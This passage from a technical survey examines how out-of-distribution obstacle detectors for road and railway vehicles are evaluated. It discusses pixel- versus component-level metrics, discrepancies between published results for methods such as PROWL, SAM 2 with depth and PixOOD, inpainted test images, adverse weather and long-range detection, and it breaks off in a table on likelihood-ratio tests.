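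If only the road counts, precision rises to 2%. In RoadObstacle21 the known road surface makes up 39% of an average image, about 820,000 pixels here, so a false-positive rate of 5.58% gives 46,000 false positives. PixOOD's FPR95 of 0.3% on this track gives a precision of 28%, and the best trained method's 0.08% would give 59%. Both 5.58% and 0.3% look small in a results table, but precision is about 14 times higher at the lower rate.

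Class imbalance also affects AUPRC, and the effect differs between test sets. A detector that scores pixels at random flags unknown and known ones in proportion to their numbers, so its precision at every threshold equals the share of pixels that are unknown. Its AUPRC would be about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21. A detector that catches 90% of unknown pixels and wrongly flags 1% of known ones on both tracks has a precision of 94% on RoadAnomaly21 and 22% on RoadObstacle21. Equal AUPRC values on the two tracks therefore don't indicate equal performance.

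### When only the road counts

On the obstacle track and on LostAndFound, everything outside the road is void, so a detector isn't penalised for flagging the sky, houses or hedges. This helps the SAM 2 method, which gives most of these regions a high anomaly score. It also means that the results don't reflect the background false alarms that VL-Anomaly was designed to reduce.

Shoeb and colleagues point out that a deployed system would need another network to find the drivable area, and that the task then becomes separating foreground from background on a known surface. The benchmark score doesn't include that network's errors. For example, if the network mistook a pallet at the roadside edge of the lane for pavement, the deployed system would never check the pallet, but the benchmark would still test the detector on that region.

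### Counting obstacles instead of pixels

A car has to avoid obstacles, but pixel measures can almost completely hide the ones a detector misses. Suppose a test set contains one obstacle of 20,000 pixels and ten of 100 pixels each. A detector that finds all of the large one and misses all ten small ones has a pixel recall of 95.2%. That is above the 95% recall at which FPR95 is measured, even though the detector found only one obstacle in eleven.

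Chan and colleagues therefore also score components, which are connected groups of pixels with the same label. For a real obstacle they take all flagged regions that touch it and calculate an adjusted IoU, called sIoU:

sIoU = (obstacle pixels that are flagged) / (pixels in the obstacle or in those regions, leaving out any that lie on other obstacles)

Suppose an obstacle has 400 pixels and a flagged region of 500 pixels covers 300 of them. Their union is 600 pixels, so ordinary IoU is 300 / 600, or 50%. If 100 of the region's other 200 pixels lie on a neighbouring obstacle, sIoU excludes those 100 from the union and rises to 300 / 500, or 60%. Merging two adjacent obstacles into one region makes no difference to a driver, and sIoU does not penalise a detector for it.

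An obstacle counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold τ. A flagged region counts as a false alarm if the share of it on real obstacles is at most τ. In the example, that share is 400 / 500, or 80%. These counts give an F1 score for each τ, and the benchmark averages the scores over eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

Maximized Entropy, a method trained with auxiliary outliers, had the best AUPRC among the original entries on RoadObstacle21, at 85.1%, and an FPR95 of 0.8%. Yet even at the most lenient limit it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and raised 151 false alarms. At a limit of 0.5 it missed 177. Some of the missed obstacles had a few flagged pixels, which might be enough to make a car brake, but missing a third of all obstacles is a lot for a detector with such good pixel scores.

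Even these counts are optimistic in one respect. Counting regions requires a threshold, and by default the benchmark uses the one with the best pixel F1 on the test set itself, which can be found only with the correct labels. Shoeb and colleagues object that developers rarely have enough labelled unknown objects to find such a threshold. They add that some detectors work well only within a narrow range of thresholds, which neither AUPRC nor this procedure reveals.

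They also criticise the rule that deletes flagged regions of fewer than 50 pixels on the obstacle track. Chan and colleagues chose this limit to match the smallest labelled obstacles, and developers can submit finished masks instead of using the default procedure. But if a detector flags only 40 pixels of a 60-pixel obstacle, the default procedure deletes them and the obstacle counts as missed. It also deletes small false alarms, so a detector that scatters hundreds of 40-pixel false alarms over the road is not penalised for them. Seen through the same camera, the pallet from the previous section covers 50 pixels at about 116 metres.

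### Scores by what a method needs

The table lists AUPRC in percent, starting with the methods that ask least of the developer. All of them also use large pretrained networks.

| Method | What the developer supplies | RoadAnomaly | RoadObstacle21 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2 with depth | Prompt positions | 14.6 (100 images) | 51.3 | Varghese and colleagues |
| PROWL with CutLER | Class list, 380 outlined objects | 75.25 (number of images not given) | 73.53 (labelled images only) | Sinhamahapatra and colleagues |
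| InternImage clusters | Labelled street images | 50.0 (60 images) | – | Nayal and colleagues |
| cDNP | Labelled street images | 85.6 (60 images) | – | Nayal and colleagues |
| RbA without outliers | Labelled street images | – | 87.9 | Shoeb and colleagues |
| PixOOD | Labelled street images | – | 88.9 | Shoeb and colleagues |
| VL-Anomaly | Labelled street images, auxiliary outliers | 79.2 (60 images), 95.1 (100 images) | 91.0 | He and colleagues |
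| RbA with outliers | Labelled street images, auxiliary outliers | 90.3 (60 images) | 95.1 | Nayal and colleagues, Shoeb and colleagues |

RbA ("rejected by all") flags pixels that none of Mask2Former's masks assigns to a known class. Nayal and colleagues list a result of 95.2% for OodDINO, a trained method, on the older RoadAnomaly dataset.

On the obstacle track, labels for the known classes seem to help considerably. The two methods that use these labels but no unknown objects reach about 88%, against 51% for SAM 2 with depth. All three figures are for the hidden test set, although Varghese and colleagues do not say outright that they submitted their results, only that the test labels are unavailable. Their table compares their method only with older ones that read uncertainty from a segmentation network, the best of which reaches 31%. It omits PixOOD, which they do include in their comparison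 on video.

On RoadAnomaly21, SAM 2 with depth scores 14.6%, about the same as a random detector. Varghese and colleagues attribute this to the method's scope, because many of the unknown objects in that dataset are not on the road. The method also gives high scores to sky and houses, which count against it here but are ignored in the obstacle track. On RoadObstacle21, where a random detector would score 0.3%, it reaches 51.3%, a strong result for a method that uses SAM 2 and the depth model without further training.

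Methods rank differently when they are scored on whole obstacles instead of pixels. On LostAndFound, PixOOD has the higher AUPRC (85.1% against 71.5%), but SAM 2 with depth has the lower FPR95 (3.2% against 4.5%) and the higher component F1 (49.6% against 44.4%). Among the trained methods on RoadObstacle21, RbA has the best AUPRC but a component F1 of only 57%. LR, which combines likelihood ratios with masks from the Segment Anything model, has an AUPRC three points lower but a component F1 of 78%, so choosing between the two by AUPRC alone would favour the detector that is much worse at delineating whole obstacles.

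Distance and density methods have improved markedly. Chan and colleagues tested a Mahalanobis detector and a normalising flow on features from networks trained on Cityscapes. On LostAndFound, which resembles Cityscapes, they scored 55% and 62% AUPRC respectively. On RoadObstacle21, which has unfamiliar road surfaces, they scored 21% and 0.8%. PixOOD, which measures distances between DINOv2 features, scored 85% on LostAndFound and 89% on RoadObstacle21. The better features probably explain much of the improvement, though PixOOD also stores many more examples per class and learns a class score.

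### What examples of unknown objects add

Shoeb and colleagues list RbA with and without auxiliary outliers, which allows a fairly direct comparison. On RoadObstacle21, adding the outliers raised AUPRC from 87.9% to 95.1% and cut FPR95 from 3.33% to 0.08%, a factor of about 40. Component F1 rose by only seven points. The main benefit was therefore fewer false alarms when the threshold is low enough to detect 95% of obstacle pixels, including hard ones.

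Shoeb and colleagues also trained a segmentation network on top of DINOv2 and scored each pixel by the entropy of its softmax shares, which is high when the shares are nearly equal. When the network was trained without outliers, AUPRC was 37% on LostAndFound and 43% on RoadObstacle21. After further training with objects from COCO as outliers, it rose to 85% and 82%.

PixOOD reaches similar or better values with DINOv2 features and no outlier examples. A simple confidence score therefore seems to need examples of unknown objects far more than a good distance score does. PixOOD still has the higher FPR95 on LostAndFound, at 4.5% against 1.2%.

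Training with outliers also lowered the network's mean IoU on the known classes, by 1.6 points for Maximized Entropy and 2.5 points for RbA in tests by Shoeb and colleagues. A car meets pedestrians far more often than lost pallets, so a small loss in accuracy on pedestrians could outweigh a large gain on pallets. Shoeb and colleagues also ask whether an object is still unknown if the detector has trained on similar things, and note that researchers have hardly studied how the choice of outliers affects the results. The stuffed toys and tree stumps in RoadObstacle21 may resemble the household objects and animals in COCO more closely than real debris does.

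### Video

Two other datasets consist of video. Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) has 20 recordings with 13 kinds of object, and Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences (WOS) has 44 recordings with moving objects such as dogs, rolling balls and skateboards. Annotators labelled every eighth frame, giving 1,129 labelled images for SOS and 938 for WOS. SOS runs at 25 frames per second, so its labelled frames are about a third of a second apart and often nearly identical.

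| Method | SOS: AUPRC | SOS: component F1 | WOS: AUPRC | WOS: component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 94.8% | 47.2% | 97.6% | 43.4% |
| SAM 2 with depth | 93.3% | 33.7% | 74.3% | 15.1% |

These figures come from Varghese and colleagues. On SOS, the two methods have almost the same pixel-level score but differ at the obstacle level, so the pixel score again misses a difference that would matter on a road. The depth check helped narrow this difference by raising the SAM 2 method's component F1 on SOS from 23% to 34%.

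Varghese and colleagues also measured tracking accuracy, which is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false alarms and mix-ups between objects) to labelled objects. Their method scored slightly below zero on both sets, so it made more errors than there were objects to track. PixOOD scored 0.41 on SOS and 0.00 on WOS, so even with a pixel AUPRC of 98%, it could not reliably follow a rolling ball from frame to frame. The best score on WOS was 0.37, from a method that also uses later frames and so couldn't run in a moving car.

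### Which images PROWL's scores come from

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues report that they calculated scores only on RoadAnomaly and RoadObstacle images with public labels, but they don't say how many there were. Chan and colleagues released 30 labelled images for RoadObstacle21, so the 73.53% was probably calculated on about 30 images. This makes any comparison with PixOOD's 88.9% on 327 hidden images rough at best.

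The paper is less clear about which RoadAnomaly images it used. It describes the SegmentMeIfYouCan version, which has 10 labelled images, but some of its comparison figures belong to the older set of 60. It lists AUPRC values of 45.1% for PEBAL and 79.7% for Mask2Anomaly, two methods trained with outliers. He and colleagues, who report the two sets separately, give exactly these values for the 60 images, and 49.1% and 88.7% for RoadAnomaly21. The paper's figures for DenseHybrid and Maximized Entropy match neither of their sets of results, but may come from the 10 labelled images. The column therefore seems to mix at least two sets of images, and PROWL's 75.25% could belong to either.

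The paper also claims that PROWL outperforms methods trained with labels but without auxiliary outliers on RoadObstacle. The only such method with a RoadObstacle score in its table is Maskomaly, which Sinhamahapatra and colleagues ran themselves and which scored 0.96%. The comparison omits RbA without outliers and PixOOD, which score about 88% on the hidden images. The table therefore supports the claim against Maskomaly but provides little evidence about other methods of this kind.

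PROWL's scores at a fixed threshold suggest that it tends to outline a small obstacle well or miss it altogether, as one would expect from a method that can report only objects with a mask. On RoadObstacle, PROWL with CutLER has a mean IoU of 49.2% and an F1 of 53.3%. Within a single image, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 49% in every image would give an F1 of 66%. If the reported scores are averages over images, the lower F1 means that IoU must vary widely. For example, an IoU of 84% in 58% of the images and zero in the rest would produce both averages. Other mixtures are possible, but all of them need many images near one extreme or the other. On RoadAnomaly, where the objects are large, the F1 of 85% is close to the 86% that the same IoU in every image would give.

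### False positives "at the best TPR (or 95%)"

PROWL's most striking result is a false-positive rate of 1.75% on RoadAnomaly, where every other method in the paper's comparison has at least 6.9%. The paper reports these rates "at the best TPR (or 95%)". TPR is the true-positive rate, or recall, so if a method never reached 95% recall, its false-positive rate may have been measured at a lower recall.

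PROWL's AUPRC suggests that this happened. Given the proportions of anomalous and normal pixels in RoadAnomaly21, a false-positive rate of 1.75% at 95% recall means a precision of 90%. A detector with 90% precision at that recall would normally have an AUPRC above 90%, unless its few false positives had the highest scores, but PROWL's AUPRC is 75%. The five other methods in the table with an AUPRC between 66% and 80% have false-positive rates between 12% and 19%.

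PROWL with CutLER cannot flag an object that has no mask, however low the threshold. If the masks cover only 80% of the unknown pixels, recall cannot exceed 80%, and the false-positive rate cannot exceed the share of known pixels that lie inside masks. Under the strict definition of FPR95, such a detector reaches 95% recall only by flagging the entire image, so its FPR95 is 100%. This seems to have happened on LostAndFound to LR, another method that depends on masks. Shoeb and colleagues list LR with an AUPRC of 83.7%, the second best in their table, and an FPR95 of exactly 100%. PROWL's false-positive rates of 1.75% and 5.58% should therefore not be ranked against FPR95 values from other papers unless its recall is known.

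### Figures that differ between papers

Published scores for the same method on a dataset of the same name can differ by more than competing methods do. For cDNP on RoadAnomaly, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues report an AUPRC of 79.8% and an FPR95 of 18.2%, while Nayal and colleagues report 85.6% and 9.8%. PROWL trails cDNP by 4.5 points according to one source and 10 according to the other. RbA has 85.4% in one paper and 90.3% in the other. Neither paper specifies which version or network it used for these figures, and a difference in either could explain the gap.

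Changes in scoring software can also affect reported results. Chan and colleagues reported a component F1 of 54.2% for Maximized Entropy on RoadObstacle21, while Shoeb and colleagues list 48.5%. The average sIoU and the average precision of the flagged regions are the same in both papers, so the detector's output was probably identical and only the calculation of F1 had changed.

Labels such as "training-free" are also unreliable. Nayal and colleagues mark PEBAL as training-free in their results table, but their text describes it as trained with outliers. They also mark cDNP as training-free, although it relies on a segmentation network trained on thousands of labelled images. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues call Maskomaly both zero-shot and supervised in the same paragraph, because it uses a network that others trained with labels and does no further training.

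Testing PROWL on Chan and colleagues' server could remove much of this uncertainty. As they describe it, the benchmark needs only one anomaly score per pixel, from any network, and also accepts finished masks. PROWL produces both the scores and the masks. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues argue that zero-shot methods are not directly comparable because the benchmark's software requires raw scores for a fixed list of classes, which contradicts Chan and colleagues' description.

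## What happens when settings, scenes and domains change

Every benchmark score depends on settings that a developer chose, such as thresholds and prompts. An ablation changes one setting and keeps the rest fixed, so that any change in the result comes from that setting. A transfer test keeps the settings and changes the scenes, for example from city streets to railways. Both tests are important for zero-shot detectors. These detectors need no training in a new domain, but their thresholds may still need adjusting there, using labelled examples of unknown objects that are rarely available in a new domain.

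### PROWL's two thresholds

PROWL's default thresholds are 0.2 for the confidence of CutLER's masks and 0.55 for the OOD score. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues varied only the mask threshold, mean IoU was highest at 0.7 on RoadAnomaly, 0.5 on Fishyscapes Static and 0.2 on RoadObstacle. They attribute these differences to object size.

A car can't use a different confidence threshold for each dataset, since one drive may include a cow at 15 metres and a pallet at 80. Suppose CutLER outlines the cow with a confidence of 0.9, the pallet with 0.3 and a patch of repaired asphalt with 0.4. Any threshold that keeps the pallet also keeps the asphalt, and the method then has to use its prototypes to classify the asphalt as road. The results at a threshold of 0.2 are therefore the most relevant to a vehicle. The paper doesn't say whether its main road results used 0.2 on all three datasets.

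With the mask thresholds set to these best values, the best score threshold was 0.55 on RoadAnomaly, 0.60 on RoadObstacle and 0.7 on Fishyscapes Static. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues attribute the high value to the similarity between Fishyscapes Static and Cityscapes, which supplied both the dataset's backgrounds and PROWL's prototypes. In the four-patch example used earlier to explain PROWL's scores, raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.7 lowers the similarity cut-off from 0.61 to 0.52. In familiar scenes, PROWL can therefore require a much worse match before it flags anything. A vehicle that leaves the city for a forest road would need a different threshold, but PROWL has no mechanism for changing it.

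These best values are uncertain. Finding them required the test labels, and RoadObstacle and Fishyscapes Static have only about 30 publicly labelled images each, so a few unusual images could change which values score best. The two thresholds can also partly compensate for each other, so varying one at a time can miss a better combination. For example, if a strict mask threshold has already removed the repaired asphalt, the score threshold no longer has to reject it.

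Other settings made less difference. Five prototypes per class gave a good AUPRC, and the gains levelled off from about 15. For roads, a developer could therefore outline 285 objects instead of 380 with very little loss in AUPRC. Three separate sets of 20 samples gave very similar results. The largest DINOv2 network has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but it was only marginally better and much slower.

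However, all of these samples came from Cityscapes, whose images show mild weather and good light. A car photographed at night may add a lot even if a sixteenth car from Cityscapes adds nothing. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues call for tests with samples from other datasets.

### Five points and a box

Varghese and colleagues tested how the prompt affects SAM 2 as a detector of gaps in the road. The table gives the results for LostAndFound and the SOS videos:

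| Prompt | LostAndFound: AUPRC | LostAndFound: FPR95 | SOS: AUPRC | SOS: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point on the road | 4.48% | 11.30% | 7.05% | 100% |
| Three points on the road, two above it | 24.46% | 4.88% | 18.89% | 4.47% |
| The same five points and a box | 71.13% | 3.20% | 93.34% | 0.22% |

All three rows use the same networks. On LostAndFound, changing only the prompt shifts AUPRC by 67 points, far more than the 14 points that separate the finished method from PixOOD. The method needs no training, but its performance depends heavily on finding the right prompt.

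The box almost triples AUPRC on LostAndFound but reduces FPR95 only from 4.88% to 3.20%. FPR95 depends on the obstacle pixels that are hardest to detect, whereas AUPRC also depends on which pixels have the highest scores. Without the box, many known pixels must have scored higher than the obstacles. A developer who looked only at FPR95 would have thought the box was a minor improvement.

The experiment changes the kind of prompt but not its position. It therefore doesn't show what happens if the camera sits higher, as in a lorry, or if the road bends so sharply that one of the three road points lands on the verge. These changes would be easy to test by moving the points, which requires no new images.

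After scoring the pixels, the method removes false alarms in several steps. The next table shows the component F1 after each step:

| Step added | LostAndFound | SOS |
|---|---|---|
| Search only inside the widened road mask | 48.87% | 2.93% |
| Remove the car's own bonnet | 49.14% | 2.91% |
| Remove candidates under 200 pixels | 48.89% | 23.02% |
| Remove candidates level with the road | 49.58% | 33.65% |

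LostAndFound and SOS both show German street scenes, but the last three filtering steps together add less than one point on LostAndFound and 31 points on SOS. About two thirds of the SOS gain comes from the size limit and one third from the depth check.

Removing the bonnet seems to achieve nothing on SOS, although Varghese and colleagues name the bonnet as one of two recurring errors there. The order of the steps may explain this, because the table is cumulative and each step's apparent value depends on the steps before it. Suppose the method finds the only obstacle in an image but also flags the bonnet and 60 small fragments. F1 is 2 / (2 + 61) = 3.2%, and removing the bonnet first leaves it at 3.2%. Removing the fragments first raises F1 to 67%, and removing the bonnet then raises it to 100%.

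Varghese and colleagues designed the bonnet and size filters after analysing false alarms on SOS, so the SOS result is not a test on unseen data, although they say they didn't tune the size limits on the evaluation data. RoadObstacle21 is a better test because its labels are hidden, so it couldn't be used for the ablations. The method's F1 there was 43.2%, not far below its score on LostAndFound, while the best older method in the same comparison reached 9.4%. The prompt and filters therefore transferred well to other road surfaces. On the Wuppertal sequences, F1 was only 15.1%. Some of those recordings come from static cameras, which a prompt designed for a car may not suit.

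### PROWL on rails, at sea and in India

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tried PROWL on railway and maritime images, with new prototypes for each, and on Indian roads with the prototypes from Cityscapes. The table gives its mean IoU there and on the road datasets:

| Test images | Known classes | IoU without masks | IoU with CutLER masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 19 | 38.46% | 75.22% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 19 | 39.43% | 64.79% |
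| RoadObstacle | 19 | 6.79% | 49.16% |
| Railway, inpainted obstacles | 6 | 8.01% | 83.29% |
| Sea | 2 | 62.35% | 73.30% |
| Indian roads, 20 images | 19 | 26.46% | 55.99% |

On railways, PROWL fails without CutLER's masks but achieves the best result in the table with them. The railway class list omits vegetation and buildings, so PROWL on its own flags them. For example, if PROWL flags all 20,000 pixels of an obstacle but also 230,000 pixels of trees and houses, the IoU is only 20,000 / 250,000, or 8%. CutLER draws no masks around most of this scenery, so the flags on it disappear.

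The short list may not fully explain the low IoU in the railway test. PROWL without masks had an even lower IoU on RoadObstacle, although the 19 Cityscapes classes include vegetation and buildings. When obstacles are small, a few false detections of any origin are enough to lower the IoU sharply. Repeating the railway test with vegetation and buildings on the list would separate the effect of the short list from that of small obstacles. This would take about 20 more outlined samples, but the paper doesn't include it.

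Relying on masks to make up for classes missing from the list is also risky. CutLER ignored the distant vegetation in the test images, but it might outline a bush beside the track, which PROWL would then report as an unknown object. Adding "vegetation" to the list would prevent that false alarm, but a fallen tree on the rails would also match a known class.

A person standing on the track matches a listed class, so a train needs a separate rule for known objects in the wrong place. If a developer added cars to the list to stop PROWL from flagging traffic on a parallel road, that rule would have to cover cars too.

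PROWL does well at sea even without masks, because sky and sea are the only listed classes and there is no harmless scenery left to flag by mistake. This also makes the test easier, since a detector only has to recognise water and sky. Large areas dominate the IoU. If a shoreline covers 100,000 pixels and a buoy covers 300, missing the buoy lowers the IoU by 0.3 points, though a small vessel could well hit the buoy.

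The Indian test is the most realistic of the three because the obstacles are real animals, the streets differ greatly from German ones, and Sinhamahapatra and colleagues kept the default thresholds of 0.55 and 0.2. The IoU with masks was 19 points lower than on RoadAnomaly, which also contains many large objects. Besides animals, PROWL often flagged other things that were not on the Cityscapes list. These flags are correct by PROWL's definition of unknown but would not help a driver.

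The 55.99% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 images. If IoU varied between images with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for a detector that finds some objects and misses others, the standard error would be 30 / √20, or about 7 points.

As on RoadObstacle, the gap between F1 and IoU limits how many images PROWL can have missed completely, if both measures are averages over images. With masks, PROWL can have missed at most 42% of the images on RoadObstacle, 15% on the Indian roads (3 of 20) and about 1% on the railway. Small real obstacles on roads thus seem much harder for PROWL than the inpainted ones on rails.

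### What inpainted obstacles can prove

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues made their own railway test because they found no public dataset with unknown objects on railways. A later benchmark suite, *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026), has five challenges covering track detection, object detection, vegetation, tracking and camera motion, but none is about unknown obstacles.

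To make a test image, the researchers took a photograph from RailSem19, a collection of views from trains and trams, and marked the position of an object. A diffusion model, which generates images from text, replaced that object with one described in a prompt. The Segment Anything model then outlined the new object at the marked position, and this outline served as the correct answer for the test.

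The diffusion model adds an obstacle by replacing an existing object, so it needs a plausible object to replace, a limit the researchers acknowledge. An empty stretch of track has no such object, so the test probably contains few small obstacles lying alone between the rails. The labels may also favour PROWL, because Segment Anything and CutLER both outline an object most reliably when it stands out from its surroundings.

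de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, designed a more careful procedure for roads. They insert an object into a chosen area such as the road surface, so they can also place it on empty asphalt. A segmentation model then looks for the object, and they discard the image if the model can't find it. They blend the result with the original photograph to undo accidental changes, for instance to lane markings.

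They also insert known objects such as cars and people. Otherwise every generated object in the test would be unknown, and a detector could score well by recognising traces of the image generator. PROWL has never trained on inpainted images, so it can't have learned this shortcut. But unnatural textures could still lower an object's similarity to the prototypes. Inpainting a few people into the railway images would be a simple way to check for this, since PROWL should recognise them. The description of the railway test doesn't mention inserting any known objects.

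Inpainted objects appear realistic enough to teach a network something about real ones. de Jorge and colleagues trained one segmentation model on street scenes with inpainted animals and another on real photographs of animals. Tested on real photographs, the models reached a mean IoU of 93.14% and 94.75% respectively. They also compared inpainting with the usual method of pasting objects from COCO into street scenes, with the same object categories. Training RbA with inpainted instead of pasted outliers raised its AUPRC on the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound from 70.9% to 78.9%. But the same change lowered the AUPRC of RPL, another detector trained with outliers, from 78.3% to 68.0% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly images. Because these experiments concern training, they give only indirect support for using inpainted objects as test obstacles.

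The main advantage of inpainting is that researchers can change the scene while keeping the kinds of object the same. De Jorge and colleagues inserted objects from the same list of 25 unknown classes into three collections: Cityscapes, Indian roads, and ACDC, which has street scenes in adverse conditions. If a detector finds the objects in Cityscapes but not in ACDC, the change of scene is the likely cause. Researchers can't separate the effects of object and scene using photographs from the web, because certain objects usually appear in certain scenes, such as camels in deserts.

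Running PROWL on the original photograph as well as the version with an inserted obstacle would show how many false alarms it raises when there is no obstacle, which the road benchmarks don't measure.

Misses on inpainted objects are more informative than hits. If PROWL misses a clearly visible inpainted boulder, it will probably have trouble with real boulders too, but if it finds the boulder, the generator may have made it easy to detect. Discarding images in which a segmentation model can't find the object also removes some of the hardest cases, such as a grey box on grey ballast. The railway IoU of 83.29% therefore shows that PROWL can run in a new domain with little preparation, but it is weak evidence about how often PROWL would miss a real obstacle.

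### A prototype autoencoder on a commuter train

*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) uses real railway images. Three of the four researchers work for DB InfraGO, which runs most of Germany's rail network. Their method, ProtoDistVAE, checks small image crops that an object detector has labelled as a person or a train, rather than searching a whole scene.

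An autoencoder is a pair of networks. An encoder compresses an image to a shorter list of numbers z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from z. ProtoDistVAE also learns one prototype per class in the compressed space and bases its class scores on the distance d_k from z to the prototype of class k:

s_k = −(d_k / 2)²

Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Training rewards correct classes, accurate reconstructions and a compact cluster around each prototype. The pull towards the prototype weakens as an image gets closer to it, because the slope of (d/2)² is d/2. Images of different people can therefore keep slightly different values of z, which the decoder needs to reconstruct each image.

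A crop is suspicious if its distances to the prototypes are unusual or if the decoder reconstructs it badly. An unknown object may land near the "person" prototype by chance, but the decoder would then tend to produce something like a person, which would differ from the input. ProtoDistVAE puts the distance score and the reconstruction error on a common scale using validation images of known classes, then uses the larger.

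The reconstruction error matters because the probabilities alone can be misleading. A crop at distances of 1 from "person" and 4 from "train" gets scores of −0.25 and −4, so "person" has a probability of 97.7%. A crop far from both, at distances of 10 and 11, gets scores of −25 and −30.25, but its probability of "person" is even higher, at 99.5%. The softmax problem from the first section therefore also occurs in a network that measures distances. An alternative score, the ratio d_person / (d_person + d_train), separates the two crops, with 0.20 for the first and 0.48 for the second.

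The data came from a camera on a commuter train in normal operation. The dataset has 8,351 crops of people, 8,340 of trains and 5,001 of "non-objects", all resized to 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers trained on 60% of the people and trains and used the non-objects only for testing. ProtoDistVAE reached an AUROC of 87.9% with the distance ratio and 88.8% with the softmax probability, each combined with the reconstruction error. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown crop scores higher than a randomly chosen known one, so random guessing would get 50%. ProtoDistVAE and PixMix, which mixes fractal patterns into the training images, did best, and nearest-neighbour scoring also did well.

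The non-objects are crops in which the detector had reported a person or train that wasn't there. The test therefore measures how well ProtoDistVAE filters out false alarms about known classes. It contains no unknown obstacles, such as wheelbarrows or fallen trees. ProtoDistVAE might well flag a crop of a wheelbarrow, but it would give the same warning for a crop of empty background, even though a train should brake only for the wheelbarrow. It also never receives the wheelbarrow if the object detector draws no box around it.

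Orglmeister and colleagues attribute the good result partly to uniform data, because the train's camera recorded people and other trains from similar angles, with little variation in weather and light. On public image collections, performance fell as variety grew. ProtoDistVAE had an AUROC of 99.9% or more with handwritten digits as the known data, but only 69.6% on the harder ImageNet test, where nearest-neighbour scoring reached 80.8%. Snow and low winter sun would make the railway data more varied too, so the 88.8% may not hold year-round.

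### Rain, fog and darkness

Weather tests have so far concentrated on detectors that trained on unknown objects. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, collected 468 photographs of unusual objects from the web, 250 in clear weather and 218 in rain, snow, fog, sandstorms or at night. PEBAL and RPL in the table trained with auxiliary outliers, while maximum softmax needs none:

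| Method | AUPRC, clear | AUPRC, adverse | FPR95, clear | FPR95, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 32.85% | 19.28% | 68.32% | 83.06% |
| PEBAL | 40.38% | 21.33% | 55.41% | 84.16% |
| RPL | 65.42% | 49.67% | 43.60% | 61.42% |

In bad weather, RPL wrongly flags 61% of known pixels as unknown when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown ones, which makes it useless at that threshold. It performed better to begin with because it was trained on unknown objects, but its performance still declined. PEBAL lost more AUPRC than plain softmax.

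The clear and adverse photographs show different places and objects, so weather may not account for the whole difference. *ClimaOoD* (2025) found smaller effects in synthetic scenes. RPL's AUROC in city streets fell only from 98.10% to 97.80% in adverse weather. Generated weather may be milder than real weather, and AUROC changes little when unknown pixels are rare and a small share of the known ones start to score highly. The largest losses in *ClimaOoD*, 3 to 5 points of average precision, occurred in tunnels and at night. Xia and colleagues, by contrast, found that RPL and another trained detector performed comparatively well in night, frost and fog, and worst in sandstorms, blizzards and rain.

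The only evidence on how PROWL handles such changes is its failures in dark scenes, mentioned earlier. Xia and colleagues included neither PROWL nor PixOOD in their comparison. The inpainted ACDC images would be a convenient test for both.

Ordinary object detectors have been tested on railways under controlled conditions. For *SynRailObs*, Guo and Rambach (2025) trained detectors on railway scenes with people, animals, rocks, vehicles and random textured shapes pasted in. The random shapes stood for unforeseen obstacles. They then tested the detectors on an 80-metre stretch of real track in Chengdu, using machines to produce rain and smog. Because the site stayed the same, this test isolates the effects of rain and smog better than photographs from the web do.

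The researchers measured mean average precision, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the real object by at least half. Four detectors scored between 59% and 64% in normal conditions, 50% to 54% in rain, 36% to 47% in fog and 29% to 34% in the dark. The background images used for training included sun, rain and snow but neither fog nor darkness, which Guo and Rambach consider the likely reason for the larger drops in those conditions. PROWL might lose less accuracy because its frozen foundation model was trained on far more varied images, but nobody has run it on this track.

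### Long range on railways

Distance is a harder problem for trains than for cars. On the Chengdu track, mean average precision fell from about 70% within 15 metres to about 40% near 75 metres. At 70 metres, obstacles were less than 20 pixels across.

A train that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 386 metres to stop from 100 km/h. It can stop within 75 metres only from 44 km/h or less, even if braking starts instantly. With the same camera, an obstacle 20 pixels wide at 70 metres would be under 4 pixels wide at 386 metres, about a quarter of the width of one DINOv2 patch. A longer lens would make the obstacle larger in the image but narrow the view, and a curve or a bridge may still hide the track at that range.

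Guo and Rambach also report accuracies above 90% for whole events, much higher than their results for single images. Each event is a 15-second video, classified by a majority vote over 150 frames. A 15-second wait is workable for a fixed camera at a level crossing, but a train at 44 km/h covers 183 metres in that time, more than twice the length of the test track. They cite a lidar system that measures distance with laser pulses and detects obstacles up to 500 metres away, but note that such sensors cost more than cameras.

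## Whether unlikeness is the right thing to measure

Most of the detectors described so far flag whatever looks least like the known data. If one misses small obstacles or raises false alarms in fog, its developer can look for better features or a better threshold. Some researchers argue that such changes can help only to a limited extent, because a detector should measure something other than unlikeness. Statistical theory supports part of this argument.

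### The best possible test

Suppose a developer knew how the features of both known and unknown objects are distributed. The best score for a feature value x would then be the likelihood ratio, which is PixOOD's ratio turned upside down:

r(x) = p(x | unknown) / p(x | known)

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, if we flag every x whose ratio exceeds a threshold, no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more unknown objects. Flagging a range of x adds false alarms in proportion to p(x | known) and detections in proportion to p(x | unknown). A developer who can tolerate 5% false alarms therefore gets the most detections by flagging the ranges with the highest ratio first.

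Now suppose that the developer has only known data, with a single feature that follows N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Flagging everything more than 1.96 from the mean gives 5% false alarms. How many unknown objects this catches depends on their own distribution:

| Features of the unknown objects | Caught by flagging beyond 1.96 | Caught by the best test |
|---|---|---|
| N(3, 1) | 85% | 91% |
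| N(0.5, 1) | 8% | 13% |
| N(0, 0.01) | 0% | 47% |

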